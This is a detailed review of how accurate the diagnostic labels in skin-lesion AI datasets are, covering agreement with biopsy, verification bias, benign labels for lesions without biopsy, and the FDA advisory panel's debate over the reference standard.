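Daneshjou and colleagues conclude that consensus labelling from photographs can produce different amounts of noise on different skin tones. They tested only three dermatologists and reasonably decline to judge dermatologists' performance in general. They suggest that cameras may balance colours poorly, that redness is hard to capture on dark skin and that teaching materials show too few dark-skinned patients, but they did not test these explanations. The three readers' scores for overall photo quality did not differ significantly between the two groups. The public data do not include body site, so users cannot check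 whether it matters.

### How existing models did on the same photographs

The researchers also ran three models on the photographs. ModelDerm was trained mostly on clinical photographs of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm, the team's reconstruction of a well-known 2017 model, was trained on both clinical and dermatoscopic images. The third model was trained only on HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 dermatoscopic images.

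| | AUC on original test data | AUC on Diverse Dermatology Images | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Majority of three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. When the researchers left out the uncommon diseases, the three models' overall AUCs rose to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.71, still far below the original results.

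Label noise can explain only part of such a fall. The HAM10000 model was not trained on ordinary photographs, and its cut-off did not transfer to them, so it flagged only 6% of the cancers at the cut-off that suited its original data. ModelDerm flagged 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm flagged 69% and 23%, respectively.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports an average AUC loss of 0.07 on darker skin. The losses here were larger, between 0.09 and 0.15, probably in part because of the rare cancers in the dark-skin group.

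The researchers then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model by continuing their training on part of the new dataset, with its biopsy labels, and tested them on the rest. This closed the gap between light and dark skin. DeepDerm reached an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and the HAM10000 model reached 0.74 and 0.77. The training and test photographs came from the same clinics, so the improvement might be smaller at another hospital. Daneshjou and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hekler and colleagues in which a melanoma model trained on dermatologists' majority labels did worse than one trained on pathologists' diagnoses.

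### Basal cell carcinoma

A Spanish study seems to show that image labels can be nearly perfect for basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis*, Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024) had four dermatologists independently read 204 dermatoscopic images that primary care doctors had sent to a hospital in Seville. They report a kappa of 0.990 for whether a lesion was a basal cell carcinoma in the abstract, but 0.9079 in the results section. Both figures indicate almost perfect agreement, but the second is more credible because the average between pairs of readers was 0.9075.

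Doctors had biopsied 91 of the 204 lesions. All four readers had labeled all 91 as basal cell carcinoma, and the pathologists confirmed 88. The positive predictive value, the share of positive labels that are correct, was 96.7%. With only 91 cases, the true value could plausibly be between about 91% and 99%.

Verification bias limits what that figure can show. No lesion was biopsied if even one reader had called it something else, so sensitivity cannot be calculated. If a basal cell carcinoma among the other 113 lesions looked like a harmless mole to all four readers, it counts in this study as agreement.

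The other lesions in the collection may also have been easy to tell apart from basal cell carcinoma. The researchers say they selected the images at random from the hospital's remote-consultation platform. Of the 1,230 images they used to train a model, 588 showed features of basal cell carcinoma and 577 showed only a pigment network, a brown mesh that is typical of moles and counts against this cancer. A basal cell carcinoma is much easier to tell from a mole with a clear network than from a squamous cell carcinoma or a pink melanoma. One dermatologist saw a pigment network in only 16 of the 204 test images, so most of those lesions were probably basal cell carcinomas, and readers who realised this would have been inclined to agree.

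The four dermatologists agreed much less about what they saw in the images. Each marked whether seven dermatoscopic patterns, such as branching blood vessels, ulceration and blue-grey ovoid nests, were present. On average, two dermatologists gave identical answers on all seven for only 128 of the 204 images. Agreement was particularly low for the spoke-wheel pattern, which was present in only about a dozen images. One dermatologist disagreed with the others far more than they disagreed with each other.

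This matters to developers who want a model to explain its diagnosis by pointing to patterns such as spoke wheels, because a biopsy cannot confirm a reader's pattern labels. Silva-Clavería and colleagues trained the same model twice, once on one dermatologist's pattern labels and once on the combined labels of all four dermatologists. The two versions found the same patterns in only 55.5% of the test images.

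Basal cell carcinoma is probably easier to label than melanoma, even in a better-designed study. Silva-Clavería and colleagues note that it has the best-validated clinical criteria of the common skin cancers. A reader needs to recognise only one or two of its features, and one of them, branching vessels, appeared in half of the test images. Melanoma is harder to label because ordinary moles share many of its features. Atypical moles fall on a spectrum between the two, and even pathologists often disagree about them.

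### Diagnoses made in the clinic before the biopsy

Some of the disagreement between image labels and biopsy would remain even if the labeller could examine the patient. *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, by Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, provides a way to estimate how much. Between 2020 and 2023, they enrolled 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic with a lesion that a dermatologist wanted to biopsy or that had caused concern in a remote consultation. They photographed 1,290 lesions, of which doctors biopsied 1,046. Before the pathology results came back, the clinicians listed up to five diagnoses in order of likelihood.

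At Stanford, the first diagnosis on the list was right about whether the lesion was malignant or benign in 79.3% of cases. Sensitivity was 78.4% and specificity 80.0%. These clinicians could touch the lesion, use a dermatoscope and question the patient. The results varied a good deal by cancer:

| Pathologist's diagnosis | Sensitivity of the clinician's first diagnosis | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
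| Basal cell carcinoma | 81% | 91% |
| Invasive squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 97% |
| Melanoma, including in situ | 57% | 95% |

The clinicians biopsied the 43% of melanomas that they did not name first, so they did not miss them medically. But a dataset usually records one diagnosis per image, and one built from these first impressions would mislabel those melanomas. The clinicians listed melanoma among their first three diagnoses for 94% of melanomas. Chiou and colleagues caution that this figure is not very informative, because most clinicians listed both "mole" and "melanoma" for a suspicious mole.

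The scoring rules also affect these results. The researchers counted 42 severely dysplastic moles and similar growths as benign, although surgeons at both centres usually remove them completely. A clinician who suspected melanoma in one of these was marked wrong, even though the suspicion was arguably reasonable.

The photograph readers on Diverse Dermatology Images had lower sensitivity overall (71%) but higher sensitivity on common diseases (88%), with more false alarms. The difference between their results and these doesn't measure the value of seeing the patient, because they had different lesions and a different task. Someone who must say only "benign" or "malignant" can choose "malignant" whenever in doubt, while someone who must name the most likely diagnosis will often write "mole" for a lesion with a one-in-three chance of being melanoma. Measuring the value of seeing the patient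 would require an in-person diagnosis and an independent photograph reading of the same lesions, both answering the same question. Hospital archives could supply the in-person diagnoses. For *Assessment of deep neural networks*, Korean researchers used the diagnoses that 65 physicians had written on their biopsy request forms after examining the patients.

Four published models also did worse on MIDAS than in their original reports. ModelDerm's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.68, and DeepDerm detected 28% of malignant lesions. ADAE detected 97% of melanomas but correctly ruled out melanoma in only 13% of other lesions; its developers had designed it for lesions already suspected of being melanoma. All four models misclassified every tested image of 27 lesions, 20 of which were basal cell carcinomas or squamous cell carcinomas in situ. The clinicians' first diagnosis was correct for about half of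 the 27. So even basal cell carcinoma, which has the best-established visual criteria, can look like something else.

### How much the reader's experience matters

Dataset documentation often describes the labellers only as "dermatologists". A large French-led study shows how broad that term can be. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, *JAMA Dermatology*, 2026) reports on 652 physicians who took an online test a total of 1,092 times. Each attempt had 100 cases from a pool of 1,117. Each case included at least one ordinary photograph, one dermatoscopic image, and some history, and the reader chose among nine diagnostic categories. Luc Thomas, the senior author, told HMP Global Learning Network that earlier contests between doctors and software were unfair to the doctors, who often had to decide only whether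 a lesion was a mole or a melanoma. His test includes many look-alikes and some very rare tumours.

| Dermoscopy experience, or model | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians, less than 1 year | 59.1% |
| Physicians, less than 3 years | 68.2% |
| Physicians, more than 10 years | 74.2% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermatoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and history | 66.3% |

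The 68.2% figure presumably covers physicians with one to three years of experience, since those with less than a year scored much lower. Physicians with three to ten years scored about the same as the image-only version of PanDerm, a foundation model (a large model trained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks).

Experience therefore adds about 15 percentage points of accuracy, but the most experienced readers still chose the wrong category in a quarter of cases. That error rate counts confusing two benign growths the same as calling a melanoma a mole, although the second mistake would matter more.

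On the simpler question of benign or malignant, physicians had a specificity of 65% and a balanced accuracy of 0.65, according to *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so physicians overall must have caught about 65% of the cancers. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 70% for image-only PanDerm, which had a specificity of 94%. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians were more sensitive than the models. These figures don't support that for physicians overall, though the most experienced group did have the highest sensitivity.

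Anriot and colleagues do not name the test's reference standard in their abstract. In an earlier letter about the test, *Taking an Online Dermoscopy Test Improves the Practice*, Anriot, Durand and colleagues (2026) write that the images and clinical records came from an existing group of patients, but they do not explain how doctors had confirmed the diagnoses. Doctors probably confirmed the cancers by biopsy, but they may have diagnosed some of the benign lesions only through follow-up or an expert's opinion. The scores are therefore best read as agreement with the test's answer key rather than with biopsy.

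An older study from the same Lyon hospital group, *Diagnostic Concordance in Tertiary (Dermatologists-to-Experts) Teledermoscopy*, is more explicit. Seven experts, each with at least ten years of dermoscopy practice, gave opinions on pictures that dermatologists and specialised general practitioners had sent them in 2016. Marchetti, Dalle and colleagues checked these opinions against histopathology or follow-up and found full agreement in 202 of 290 cases (69.7%). The senders wanted a second opinion, so this figure reflects the experts' accuracy on difficult lesions.

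Experience may help less on the most difficult lesions. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, 157 dermatologists made 2,445 assessments of atypical pigmented spots on the face, all with a histopathological diagnosis. More experienced readers were better at recognising the easy cases and made different decisions about treatment, but their average diagnostic accuracy improved less.

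### Which cancers get the wrong label

**Melanomas with little pigment.** Most visual rules for melanoma concern colour features, such as an irregular brown network, several shades in one lesion or blue-grey areas. A melanoma that makes little or no pigment is pink or red and can be mistaken for a basal cell carcinoma, a wart, a harmless vascular growth or an inflamed bite. When a lesion lacks pigment, a dermatoscope shows mainly blood vessels, which are less specific to melanoma.

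Many datasets can't be used to measure how often image-based labels disagree with biopsy for certain kinds of melanoma because they leave those kinds out. *Efficacy of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network System for Melanoma Diagnosis*, a study from Madrid, confirmed every melanoma by histopathology but excluded pigmentless ones and those under the nails or on mucous membranes. A reader or model can score well on such a collection and still be poor at recognising the excluded kinds.

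Melanoma in situ, the earliest stage, may not yet have the irregular shape and colours that readers look for. About half of the melanomas in MIDAS were in situ, which helps to explain the 57% sensitivity. Early melanoma is especially difficult to recognise on the face, where it often looks like a flat brown sun spot. Of the 1,197 lesions in the facial study, 499 were melanomas of this type and 266 were sun spots.

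Anriot and colleagues noticed that melanomas on the palms, soles and nails seemed to be overrepresented among the cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) quotes their suggestion that public training sets contain too few of these melanomas. This explanation concerns models and may not apply to human labellers. The missed cancers matter for dark-skinned people because a larger share of their melanomas occur at these sites. The patients in Anriot's test were mostly of European origin, so it provides little evidence about dark-skinned patients.

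**Lymphoma that looks like eczema.** Mycosis fungoides often begins as flat, scaly, reddish patches. The most useful clues are that the patches last for years, tend to appear on skin that clothing covers and return after treatment, but a single close-up shows none of these. The redness may also be harder to see in photographs of dark skin. The three Stanford readers caught only about 28% of a group of uncommon cancers that included this lymphoma, even though they were looking for cancer. Someone labelling a collection of rashes may never consider lymphoma, and a biopsy is then unlikely to expose the error, as with a melanoma labelled as a mole.

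### Error rates by type of cancer

Estimates of how often a positive label for *basal cell carcinoma* is right differ widely. When four Spanish readers agreed on the diagnosis, they were right 97% of the time. In MIDAS, where a fifth of the biopsied lesions were basal cell carcinomas, the sensitivity and specificity imply that about 70% of lesions with that first diagnosis were correctly labelled. The MIDAS figure is the better guide to one clinician's label on an unselected suspicious lesion. The Spanish figure shows how much unanimity can help in a collection with few look-alikes. Single labels also miss about a fifth of these cancers.

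Invasive squamous cell carcinoma is easier to miss. Clinicians were seldom wrong when they diagnosed it, but they first gave about a third of these cancers a different diagnosis. In a dataset of photographs, the "squamous cell carcinoma" labels may therefore be fairly accurate while other cases of the same cancer appear under different labels.

Melanoma labels are unreliable, with both false positives and false negatives. Melanomas made up about 9% of the biopsied lesions in MIDAS, so the published rates imply that only about half of the lesions that a clinician named melanoma first were melanomas, as were about 4% of the lesions with some other first diagnosis. For thin and in situ melanomas, some of the disagreement comes from the pathologist's diagnosis, so better image labels would not remove all of it.

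There is no usable error rate specific to lymphomas and other rare skin cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues had 48 cases across eight diagnoses, and the readers missed nearly three quarters of them. With so many missed, image labels can't show that a collection contains none of these cancers, but 48 cases are far too few to estimate how often a photograph of mycosis fungoides is labelled "eczema".

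## Benign lesions that nobody biopsies

Almost every error rate for skin cancer labels comes from lesions that a doctor chose to biopsy. Developers also need pictures of ordinary moles, because people using a model in a clinic or on a phone will mostly point it at harmless spots.

A dataset that accepts only biopsied benign lesions holds only moles that worried someone enough to be cut out. Adding unbiopsied moles means someone must judge by eye that they are benign, and biopsy labels exist to check that kind of judgement. Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* that many existing datasets contain only lesions that doctors selected for biopsy or monitoring, usually at academic centres.

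### How missing biopsies distort a model's score

Verification bias comes in two forms. In partial verification, only some cases get the decisive test, and researchers leave the others out of the calculation. In differential verification, researchers keep every case but use a weaker test for some. For example, they might biopsy suspicious spots and rely on a dermatologist's opinion for the rest.

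In an example with invented numbers, a clinic photographs 10,000 spots, of which 100 are melanomas. A model flags 80 of the melanomas and 990 of the 9,900 benign spots, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. The clinic's dermatologists biopsy 85 of the melanomas and 400 of the benign spots, and miss the other 15 melanomas.

The model tends to flag the same spots that dermatologists chose to biopsy. It flags 75 of the 85 biopsied melanomas but 5 of the 15 melanomas they missed. It also flags 200 of the 400 biopsied benign spots, but 790 of the 9,500 benign spots that nobody biopsied.

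| Cases that the researchers count (invented numbers) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All spots, with the true diagnosis | 80% (80 of 100) | 90% (8,910 of 9,900) |
| Biopsied spots only (partial verification) | 88% (75 of 85) | 50% (200 of 400) |
| All spots, with unbiopsied ones labelled benign (differential verification) | 88% (75 of 85) | 90% (8,920 of 9,915) |

Leaving out the unbiopsied spots makes the model look much more prone to false alarms than it is, because the benign spots that remain are the ones that look most like cancer. Labelling them benign instead corrects the specificity almost completely. The measured sensitivity is too high in both cases, because the 15 missed melanomas are not counted as cancers. With differential verification, the 10 that the model also missed count as correct answers, and the 5 that it caught count as false alarms.

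The measured sensitivity is wrong here only because the model and the dermatologists miss the same melanomas. If the model had flagged 80% of the biopsied melanomas and 80% of the ones the dermatologists missed, its measured sensitivity would have been correct. A model is more likely to miss the same melanomas as dermatologists when it was trained on their labels.

### Substitutes for a biopsy

The best-established substitute for biopsy is follow-up with repeated photographs. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, accepted a mole as benign if it did not change over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. Kittler, who had more than 20 years of experience with such follow-up, decided alone whether a mole had changed. Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021), in *A patient-centric dataset of images and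 metadata for identifying melanomas*, required only six months, although some contributing hospitals waited a year or more.

A slow-growing melanoma can look the same for six months. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration debated this in July 2022, and Murad Alam, a dermatologist at Northwestern University, objected that if a group of dermatologists thinks a lesion looks benign and still thinks so three or six months later, that is "us proving that we agree with ourselves" (FDA, 2022, transcript). He made an exception for nodular melanoma, which grows quickly.

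The moles that follow-up confirms as benign are also a selected group. Dermatologists in the Vienna programme that supplied HAM10000 mostly monitor atypical moles, plus a small number of randomly chosen inconspicuous ones. They do not usually monitor harmless growths such as seborrhoeic keratoses (warty, often brown spots that are common in older people), so follow-up cannot confirm those. It also cannot confirm a harmless mole that grows, which can enter the benign class only if someone removes it.

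Expert consensus is quicker. For HAM10000, Tschandl and Kittler independently reviewed typical benign lesions that had neither a biopsy nor follow-up, and they used the label only if both gave the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. Most of these pictures came from teaching collections, so they are likely to be textbook examples. Requiring agreement removes doubtful cases but leaves in any lesion that both experts misdiagnose in the same way.

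The best available figure for how often dermatologists are wrong when they are confident a lesion is not melanoma comes from the trial of MelaFind, a computerised device for assessing moles. Steven Skates, a biostatistician on the FDA panel, said that dermatologists in the trial had judged 83 of the biopsied lesions to be definitely not melanoma, and that pathologists found melanoma in 2 of them (2.4%). With so few lesions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 8%. The trial concentrated on lesions that are hard to diagnose, so the rate for ordinary moles should be far lower.

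Confocal microscopy comes closest to histopathology because it shows individual cells. Tschandl and colleagues used it to confirm some benign keratoses on the face, most of them from a study that also followed the patients for a year. The accuracy of confocal microscopy depends heavily on the operator, and İsmail Mendi and colleagues report wide variation between users and little training for dermatology residents. It also images only the upper layers of the skin.

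The weakest substitute for a biopsy is the absence of any cancer record. Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *The SLICE-3D dataset*, used it to label benign lesions in the largest public collection of skin lesions. The photographs came from a booth where 92 cameras capture the whole body at once. Software cut out a small picture of every spot wider than 2.5 mm, and of any smaller spot that a clinician had tagged. The researchers assumed that a spot was benign if they found no pathology report for it and no clinician had marked it as biopsied. A dermatologist had examined each patient's whole skin and not found these spots concerning, but clinicians had individually tagged only 5.5% of the spots in the dataset.

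A lesion with no biopsy record is not always harmless. The patient may have gone to another hospital, or too little time may have passed for anyone to notice the cancer. The record may also be attached to the wrong picture. Kurtansky and colleagues found that their software sometimes treated one lesion as two, so a biopsied lesion could appear a second time with a benign label. They compared every biopsied lesion with the unbiopsied picture that most resembled it, found duplicates in fewer than 5% of the pairs, and removed the duplicates.

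They also left out any spot that a doctor biopsied more than three months after the photograph. This prevents some wrong benign labels, but it also discards melanomas that a dermatologist did not biopsy at first, which are the cases where software could help most.

### Three public datasets

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) used these three collections as training data for its public contests in 2018, 2020 and 2024. The share of lesions with a pathology report fell each time.

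| Dataset | Size | With pathology | Without pathology | Basis for the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (2018 contest) | 10,015 images | 53.3% | 46.7% | Follow-up, consensus or confocal microscopy |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 images | 6% | 94% | Six months or more of follow-up, or consensus |
| SLICE-3D (2024 contest) | 401,059 lesions | 0.3% | 99.7% | No biopsy on record |

In all three, every melanoma label rests on pathology, and every label without pathology is benign.

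In HAM10000, 53.3% of the images have a pathology report, but the share varies widely by source. All 2,259 images from a skin cancer practice in Queensland have one, as do 439 old photographic slides from Vienna. The share is 77.1% in Vienna's main database, but only 1.2% among the 3,954 images from MoleMax, the camera system that the hospital uses for follow-up.

Tschandl and colleagues do not give separate shares for follow-up, consensus and confocal microscopy, but their selection rules allow an estimate. Moles from MoleMax needed either a biopsy or at least 18 months of follow-up, and almost none had a biopsy, so follow-up must account for about 3,700 images, or 37% of the dataset. Consensus and confocal microscopy together account for at most about 10%.

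In HAM10000, the MoleMax system supplied 3,720 of the 6,705 mole images but only 24 of the 1,113 melanoma images. A model trained on the dataset could therefore gain accuracy by recognising MoleMax images from features unrelated to the skin. The researchers cropped the images to a common size and corrected the colours of some, but that may not remove every difference caused by the camera.

The ISIC 2020 dataset has 584 melanomas, 1,424 benign lesions with a biopsy and 31,118 benign lesions without one. Rotemberg and colleagues do not report how many of the 31,118 had follow-up and how many had only expert consensus. To reduce differences in lighting and equipment, they chose from each benign lesion's photographs so that the dates were similar for patients with and without melanoma.

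Two dermoscopy experts then checked the labels by looking at sets of 30 images with the same diagnosis and flagging any that seemed wrong. This led to the removal of 2.7% of the images they reviewed. When a set had a single wrong image, they took four seconds on average to flag it. Such a check is good at finding filing errors and obvious mistakes, but it cannot find a melanoma that looks like a mole.

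Nobody knows how many of the 31,118 unbiopsied lesions are melanomas. At the yearly rate at which moles become melanomas in men over 60 (0.003%), about one of them would become a melanoma each year. The true number is probably higher, because many of the patients attended clinics for people at high risk and a fifth of the patients had at least one melanoma in the dataset. If one unbiopsied lesion in 1,000 were a melanoma, the dataset would contain 31 undetected melanomas in addition to the 584 known ones.

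Of the 401,059 lesions in SLICE-3D, 393 are malignant, 114 are "indeterminate" and 561 are benign with a biopsy. Kurtansky and colleagues assumed that the remaining 399,991 were benign, and they call these labels weak. But unlike the other two datasets, SLICE-3D includes nearly every visible spot on 1,042 people. Older collections contain mainly the more atypical lesions, because those are the ones dermatologists usually record with a dermatoscope.

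The three datasets also treat borderline pathology reports differently. Tschandl and colleagues left out cases in which the pathologist could not rule out an early melanoma. Rotemberg and colleagues counted severely dysplastic moles as benign, and Kurtansky and colleagues put some borderline growths in the indeterminate class. A model trained on one of these datasets and tested on another may score lower because of these differences.

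### Tests that use only biopsied lesions

The MILK10k dataset (Tschandl, Akay and colleagues, 2026) contains a close-up photograph and a dermatoscopic image of each of 5,240 lesions that doctors suspected of being cancer. The lesions came from five centres, and doctors had biopsied or removed 5,016 of them (95.7%).

*A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) compared three models on 200 of the biopsied lesions, drawn at random within each of six diagnoses. Two were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, general-purpose models among the most capable available in October 2026. The third was Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015. Lynch, a dermatologist, had fine-tuned it on 68,011 skin images from the ISIC archive, after removing the test lesions and all other pictures of the same patients. Each model received both images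 of a lesion and had to name the most likely of the six diagnoses.

| Pathologist's diagnosis | Inception v3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Mole (50) | 37 | 16 | 33 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (50) | 26 | 13 | 6 |
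| All (200) | 125 (62%) | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) |

The older network did best overall, mainly because it recognised more of the harmless lesions. It had an advantage, since some of the hospitals that supplied MILK10k also supplied images to the archive on which Lynch trained it. Its training may therefore have suited it to those hospitals' cameras and patients.

GPT-6 Astra recognised only 16 of the 50 moles, but these had all been cut out, which, as Lynch notes, means they had worried a clinician. Its error rate on them therefore doesn't apply to people's moles in general. The 50 moles are like the 400 biopsied benign spots in the invented clinic, on which the model's specificity was 50%, compared with 90% overall.

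A test on biopsied lesions is good for comparing models on cases that doctors find difficult, and its benign labels are reliable. But it doesn't measure how often a model raises false alarms on everyday moles. That rate is probably lower than the rate on biopsied lesions, but a model that rarely saw ordinary moles in training may make unexpected mistakes on them. Kurtansky and colleagues call the consequences of such training gaps uncertain. The test also leaves out melanomas that no doctor suspected, because those never reached a pathologist.

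The number of false alarms per cancer also depends on how common cancer is. Half of the lesions in Lynch's study needed treatment or further care, whereas about one in 1,000 lesions in SLICE-3D was malignant. On a collection like SLICE-3D, a model with 90% specificity would raise about 40,000 false alarms and find at most 393 cancers, or roughly 100 false alarms for every cancer.

Researchers can add ordinary spots to a biopsied collection as controls. Doctors gathering the MIDAS images could also photograph a benign-looking spot at the matching place on the other side of the patient's body. However, the analysis of the models covered only the biopsied lesions, according to Stanford AIMI's *mra midas Multimodal Image Dataset for AI based Skin Cancer*. The MIDAS results therefore have the same limits as Lynch's.

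### Doctors differ in what they biopsy

Doctors who biopsy readily sample different kinds of benign moles from doctors who seldom biopsy. Veronica Rotemberg, who led the work on the ISIC 2020 dataset and sat on the FDA panel, estimated that doctors biopsy between 2 and 30 benign lesions for every melanoma they find. For other skin cancers, she thought that 50% to 80% of biopsies find cancer. She also said that a dermatologist's true sensitivity is very hard to know, because only the lesions the dermatologist chose to biopsy have a confirmed diagnosis.

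The SLICE-3D figures give a rough idea of how much hospitals differ. The table counts benign moles and similar growths that doctors biopsied within three months of the photograph, and melanomas found the same way.

| Centre | Biopsied benign moles | Melanomas | Benign moles per melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | 128 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Brisbane | 31 | 10 | 3.1 |
| New York | 168 | 65 | 2.6 |
| Athens | 13 | 6 | 2.2 |
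| Sydney | 31 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Barcelona | 67 | 42 | 1.6 |
| Vienna | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

Some of this spread reflects the mix of patients. Basel's pictures came from a clinical trial, several of the counts are tiny, and each centre gave priority to people who had already had a biopsy or a skin cancer. Separating the doctors' habits from differences between their patients would require many doctors to judge the same lesions. Doctors' personal tolerance for risk may also explain part of the spread, and Ng, Diehl and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *The Human Factor*, a short paper on why biopsy decisions vary.

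Clinics differ in how many benign moles they remove for each melanoma, which makes specificity figures from different biopsied collections hard to compare. A clinic that removes 30 will include many that look harmless, and a model will have high specificity on them. The same model would have lower specificity on moles from a clinic that removes only two.

### What the FDA's advisers said

In July 2022 the FDA, which regulates diagnostic devices in the United States, convened outside experts to discuss skin lesion analysers, its term for software and instruments that assess skin spots. The FDA had been asking developers to confirm diagnoses by histopathology, with a panel of expert pathologists agreeing on each one. Developers objected that biopsying every lesion was impractical and ethically doubtful, particularly for lesions that appear benign. They proposed relying on the opinion of one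 or more experts instead.

Every panellist who spoke on the point wanted pathology for lesions that might be melanoma. They disagreed about the rest.

Rotemberg favoured a hybrid approach, in which clearly benign lesions would be confirmed by 6 to 12 months of unchanged appearance and the agreement of three experts. She wanted each trial to decide in advance what to do when the experts disagree, and suggested a biopsy. She argued that a trial needs many benign lesions to measure specificity, and that biopsies on the face or feet, or in people who scar easily, are harmful. Neil Farber, a general physician, worried about the ethics of cutting patients only to collect data. Karen Burke, a dermatologist, pointed out that some older patients have hundreds of seborrhoeic keratoses.

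Alam wanted biopsies for benign-looking lesions too. He argued that melanomas that look benign are the greatest danger, and that a trial that treats dermatologists' opinion as the truth makes every dermatologist perfectly accurate by definition. He compared the risk of a biopsy to that of a blood draw, which Rotemberg and Burke disputed. He also expected companies to apply any exemption for "clearly benign" lesions to doubtful ones. Skates added that trials would be hard to compare if each defined "clearly benign" differently. Paula Bourelly, a dermatologist in private practice, feared that doctors would skip biopsies on darker skin because they think melanoma is unlikely there, and that developers would then learn little about irregular moles in those patients.

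Alam said that if biopsying everything was not feasible, researchers should at least biopsy a proportion of the benign-looking lesions to estimate how many cancers they were missing. This is sound in principle, but it takes many biopsies when cancers are rare. In the invented clinic, biopsying a random tenth of the unbiopsied spots would mean about 950 extra biopsies and would find only one or two of the 15 missed melanomas. Researchers could learn more from the same number of biopsies by sampling more heavily from spots that raised slight doubt, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

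The chair, Hobart Harris, said the panel generally favoured requiring histopathology, with exceptions depending on who uses the device and where. Skates replied that the panel had sounded divided to him. The Hospitalist (2022) reports that the FDA did not ask for a vote. The official record, FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), follows Harris's summary and mentions "some advocation for alternative approaches".

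The next day, the panel discussed the rules for two melanoma detectors the FDA had already approved, MelaFind and Nevisense, which measures the skin's electrical resistance. In March 2026, the FDA moved both types of device from class III, its strictest category, to class II, in which a developer notifies the agency before sale and must meet special controls (FDA, 2026). In MelaFind's trial, three months of follow-up had counted as proof that an unsuspicious lesion was benign, half the shortest period that Rotemberg proposed to the panel.

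## Inflammatory and infectious conditions labelled from photographs

A doctor who doubts that a mole is harmless can remove it and send it to a pathologist. A doubtful label of "eczema" is harder to check, because pathologists agree only fairly well on which rashes are eczema and which are psoriasis. Dataset builders therefore often ask dermatologists to label common rashes from photographs, assuming that dermatologists recognise them easily.

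Most studies of that assumption measure how well dermatologists' labels agree with each other. A few, mainly on infections, compare the labels with laboratory results, which comes much closer to measuring whether the labels are correct.

### Google's teledermatology study

The most detailed figures on agreement come from a Google study, *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. The researchers built a model to recognise 26 common conditions. Their cases came from a service through which 17 clinics in two US states sent photographs to remote dermatologists. Each case had up to six photographs, plus answers to standard questions about the patient's age, symptoms and medical history.

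Three dermatologists from a pool of 14 independently wrote up to three diagnoses for each test case. The researchers combined the answers in a weighted vote, and the winning diagnosis became the reference. They dropped 389 of the original 4,145 test cases (9%) because most of the panel thought the patient had several skin conditions or could not be diagnosed from the pictures. The results therefore apply only to cases that dermatologists considered usable.

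Six other dermatologists then diagnosed 963 of the remaining cases. Two of them saw each case. The researchers had chosen these cases to include more of the rarer conditions. A dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the panel's in 63% of cases, and their first three included it in 75%. For primary care doctors, the figures were 45% and 60%.

The 37% of cases in which the six dermatologists disagreed with the panel should not all be counted as errors, because the panel was only three more dermatologists looking at the same photographs. To see how stable the panel's diagnoses were, Liu and colleagues gave 620 of the cases to a second panel of three. The two panels chose the same leading diagnosis in 73% of cases, and an individual dermatologist from one panel agreed with one from the other in 62%. The six dermatologists therefore matched the reference about as often as two individual dermatologists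 matched each other.

The repeat also gives a minimum error rate for the panels. When two panels disagree on a diagnosis, at least one is wrong, so panels that disagree on 27% of cases must have an average error rate of at least 13.5%. The true rate could be higher, because both panels can make the same mistake and Liu and colleagues had no pathology results to reveal it.

Agreement varied widely by condition. This table covers the inflammatory, infectious and pigment conditions among the 3,756 test cases, grouped by the panel's leading diagnosis.

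| Condition | Cases | At least two of three agreed | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alopecia areata (patchy hair loss) | 98 | 92% | 74% |
| Hidradenitis (recurring boils in skin folds) | 47 | 87% | 66% |
| Vitiligo | 78 | 90% | 65% |
| Acne | 428 | 89% | 62% |
| Common wart | 88 | 93% | 60% |
| Psoriasis | 365 | 87% | 55% |
| Tinea versicolor (a yeast infection that discolours skin) | 37 | 84% | 46% |
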